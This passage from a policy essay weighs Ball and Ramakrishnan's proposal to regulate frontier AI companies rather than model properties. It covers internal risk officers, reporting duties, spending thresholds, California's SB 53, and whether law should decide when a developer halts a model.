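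Rules for companies can also cover the arrangements that matter most for built-in governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that secretly abolishes an important internal check. A rule about the properties of models would not address this, because the models would not change. A rule for companies could require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan list these possibilities without endorsing them, and say they might disagree with each other about the details.

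Their approach would give companies a better reason to be candid. A developer would have the same basic duties whether or not it found a dangerous ability, so it could not escape regulation by avoiding tests. It might have to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found and how it had looked for them. It would also report major decisions made between reports, whether or not they involved what lawyers would call a "new model". Engineers could build this routine into their work without waiting for that term to be defined.

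A high spending threshold would spare small companies most of the burden, which addresses part of the worry about large firms shaping the rules. But Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, and a group that small can easily agree on what to ask of legislators.

They consider two other objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in so small an industry. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier. They think governments would still need special rules for the leading developers and should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they have no very good answer for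 the remaining risks.

California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches, because its main duties depend on both a company's revenue and the computing power it uses to train a model. Before the law passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

Rules for companies would make the weak form of the thesis more attractive, because a company could design for duties that are likely to last. They would also make the strong form more tempting, which is a drawback of the proposal. If the law requires a chief risk officer, every developer will appoint one, just as every large American bank had done by 2008. Outsiders could then learn very little from the title about whether the officer could stop a model.

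### The premises that decide the dispute

Few people would deny that a company needs to keep records before an incident happens. That premise alone supports a modest version of the weak form, in which lawyers tell engineers early what they will have to report. Whether a company should go further depends mainly on the other three premises.

The easiest claim for developers to test is that safeguards added late cost more and are easier to waive. Anthropic or OpenAI could record when staff first asked for each safeguard, what it cost to build and how often executives granted exceptions. If safeguards planned from the start were no cheaper and no harder to waive than those added later, a company would lose little by leaving most legal work to a separate department.

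Whether the law protects an internal decision to stop depends on what it requires of rivals. If it only enforces each company's own promises, Tarn's safety lead may still have to tell the chief executive that a competitor can legally go ahead. She would be in a much stronger position if every large developer had to meet the same standard before releasing a similar model.

The strong form also needs legal definitions that match the danger closely enough for a company to rely on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of computing thresholds and Anthropic's trouble with its own capability thresholds both suggest that nobody can write such definitions yet. Until someone can, a company that uses the law to decide when to stop a model will sometimes release one its own experts would have held back.
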